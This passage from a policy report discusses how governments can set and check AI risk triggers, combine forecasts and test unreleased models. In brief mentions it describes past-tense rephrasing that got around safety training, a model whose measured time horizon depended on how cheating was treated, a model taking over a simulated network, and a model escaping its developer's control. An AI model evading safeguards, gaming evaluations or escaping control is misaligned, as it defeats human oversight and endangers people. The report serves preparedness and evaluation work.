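Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers that should lead governments to revise any plan that assumes slow progress, such as AI systems completing software projects lasting several weeks on their own or carrying out more than half of AI research. But they advise against making the response automatic. It is hard to know beforehand what a milestone will mean or which response will suit the circumstances. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, and no single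 milestone led to a dramatic change in policy.

A trigger with no consequence is easy to ignore, especially for officials who gain from delay. A compromise would be to require a named official to publish a decision within, say, 30 days of the trigger. The official could decide to do nothing but would have to give reasons.

### Who decides that a trigger has been reached

AI companies mostly judge their own thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's policy under which the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. They had to share the decision with the board and a separate trust before going ahead, but the quoted passage did not require either to approve it. Bengio and colleagues report that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks are still limited, and that no standard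 audit exists.

Anterola and colleagues also find that companies define their thresholds differently. OpenAI's threshold for cyber risk depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm the model is likely to cause. The same model could therefore cross one and not the other. Anthropic removed its undecided cyber category from its policy in February 2026. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it, so that outsiders could compare companies and check their claims. They describe their own cyber risk numbers as illustrative.

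Experts may still disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold. They could disagree about GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, because the estimate of its time horizon depended on how METR treated cheating. Mengesha and colleagues warn that such disputes can block joint action, as they have in climate negotiations.

A government can reduce the problem by deciding beforehand how many testers have to agree. Suppose three independent testers examine a model. Each has a 70% chance of reporting that the model has crossed a threshold if it has, and a 20% chance of reporting this if it has not.

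| The government acts if | Chance of acting when the model has crossed | Chance of acting when it has not |
|---|---|---|
| Any tester reports a crossing | 97% | 49% |
| Two of the three do | 78% | 10% |
| All three do | 34% | 1% |

Requiring unanimity among testers would miss two thirds of dangerous models. Officials could act on one report if the measure does little harm and can soon be reversed, such as limiting access to a model for a month. They might require two reports for a measure that would do more harm and is hard to undo. Testers who all use the same benchmark can make the same mistake, so three reports may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

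Even when everyone agrees that a trigger has been reached, a response is not guaranteed. Mengesha and colleagues note that Anthropic's current policy makes any slowdown depend on whether its rivals take verifiable measures. Company thresholds also bind only companies. If a model escaped a developer's control, a government would need its own legal powers and staff to contain it, and would need them in place before the trigger was reached.

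### Comparing with older technologies

A reference class is a group of similar past cases. Starting from how often something happened in that group helps correct the tendency to judge a threat by how vivid or coherent the story about it is.

In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues measured the effect of a course that taught the use of reference classes, among other techniques. In four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence, less than an hour of training improved accuracy scores by 6% to 11%. The experiment does not separate the benefit of reference classes from that of the other techniques. The tournament questions were about world politics and usually had clear precedents.

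The difficulty with a novel threat is choosing which group of past cases to compare it with. If AI belongs with weapons that people called revolutionary, Tracy's history suggests that its effects will probably be smaller than predicted. If it belongs with the internet, the lesson from Bommasani and colleagues is that early neglect has serious consequences later. They chose their main cases, which also include tobacco and the energy industry, to draw lessons about regulation, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often new technologies turn out to be dangerous. An analyst can at least make the estimate using two or three different groups and report how much the results differ.

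### Arguing against the estimate

A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan, system or argument. It can correct an analysis built around a single hypothesis, such as the analysis of Iraq's aluminium tubes. Schwenk (1990) pooled experiments on a simple version of this method, in which someone argues against a proposal before a decision. People made better decisions after hearing the criticism than after receiving only an expert's recommendation.

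Critics probably have to believe their own objections to be effective. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that groups came up with more and better solutions when one member really disagreed than when a member had been told to argue the opposing side. The groups worked on laboratory tasks, not intelligence estimates, but the results suggest recruiting a red team from people who already doubt the official view.

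Red teams that attack an AI model's safeguards produce clearer results. Bengio and colleagues describe researchers who got around safety training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. As with other tests of AI models, a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one.

### Acting out the conflict

Wargames are most useful for estimating whether an adversary would use a weapon and how each side would respond. In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and Armstrong tested a simple form of wargame on nine real conflicts. Students who tried to imagine themselves in each side's position predicted the actual decisions 33% of the time, and naval postgraduate students did so 31% of the time, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups that acted out the roles and negotiated with each other reached the actual decision in 60% of cases.

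The improvement is large, although nine conflicts are a small sample and the researchers gave participants a short list of possible decisions. A planner facing a novel threat has to think of the possibilities first. The method also does not show whether a weapon works, so game designers have to make an assumption about that.

A successful exercise may not change what commanders expect. In a joint Army and Navy exercise in February 1932, planes from American carriers surprised Pearl Harbor at dawn on a Sunday. Kimmel and his staff still did not expect such a raid in 1941.

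### Letting officials see it

A live demonstration can persuade an official who has discounted written warnings. The United States restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 after a demonstration, but without knowing what officials believed before and after it, we cannot tell whether their estimates became more accurate.

In June 1997, NSA hackers broke into Pentagon networks in an exercise called Eligible Receiver. The Defense Department set up a joint task force to defend its networks at the end of 1998. The exercise may not have been the main reason, because real intruders, who turned out to be teenagers, had also broken into military computers in February 1998.

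The person giving a demonstration usually chooses an attempt that works, so an official who watches one successful attack may conclude that the system always succeeds. Claude Mythos Preview took over the British institute's simulated network in three of ten attempts, and an official who saw all ten would have had a much better idea of its reliability. Showing three attempts at random would not be enough, because all three would fail about a third of the time.

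Researchers could test this by randomly assigning officials to read a report, watch one success or watch a full set of attempts, and then comparing their estimates with later results.

### Mixing specialists and superforecasters

Specialists know the technology, and superforecasters have practice at estimating probabilities. Sarma and colleagues say there is no empirical basis for giving one kind of expertise more weight than the other when predicting human-level AI. Results since 2022 are consistent with this, because specialists were closer on AI test scores and superforecasters were closer on the laboratory trial. The best evidence for using a broad panel comes from the 2022 tournament, where taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy.

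Discussion does not reliably bring opposing groups of forecasters closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance at 20%, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They worked together to find the questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds the most. Neither group moved much towards the other, and they expected one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap.

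When forecasts differ this widely, the method of combining them can determine the policy. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean is about 1.5%. If the threshold for preparing is a 5% probability, only the ordinary average would justify it. A leader should therefore see both groups' estimates and reasons as well as the combined number.

### Access to unreleased models

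Independent testing corrects for what a developer leaves out or presents too favourably. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mai and Liang, who found that outside testers often got substantially lower scores than developers had reported for the same models, partly because developers used non-standard prompts. In 2025 Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed substantially from the one it released to a public ranking.

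Those comparisons involved published scores, and most concern whether a model looks better than it is. For dangerous capabilities, governments also need to know whether a model is more capable than the developer's tests suggest. To find out, they need access before release, because leading companies have internal systems more capable than those the public can use, as Bengio and colleagues note. METR's weeks inside Anthropic led several forecasters to change their expectations by years. That is evidence that access provides new information, but it is too early to know whether the new forecasts are better.

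Access that depends on goodwill can be withdrawn when testers most need it. Executive Order 14409 leaves developers free to refuse early access, and Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to Mythos during the dispute in June. A legal right to test would prevent developers from refusing, but testers in other countries would also need an agreement between governments.
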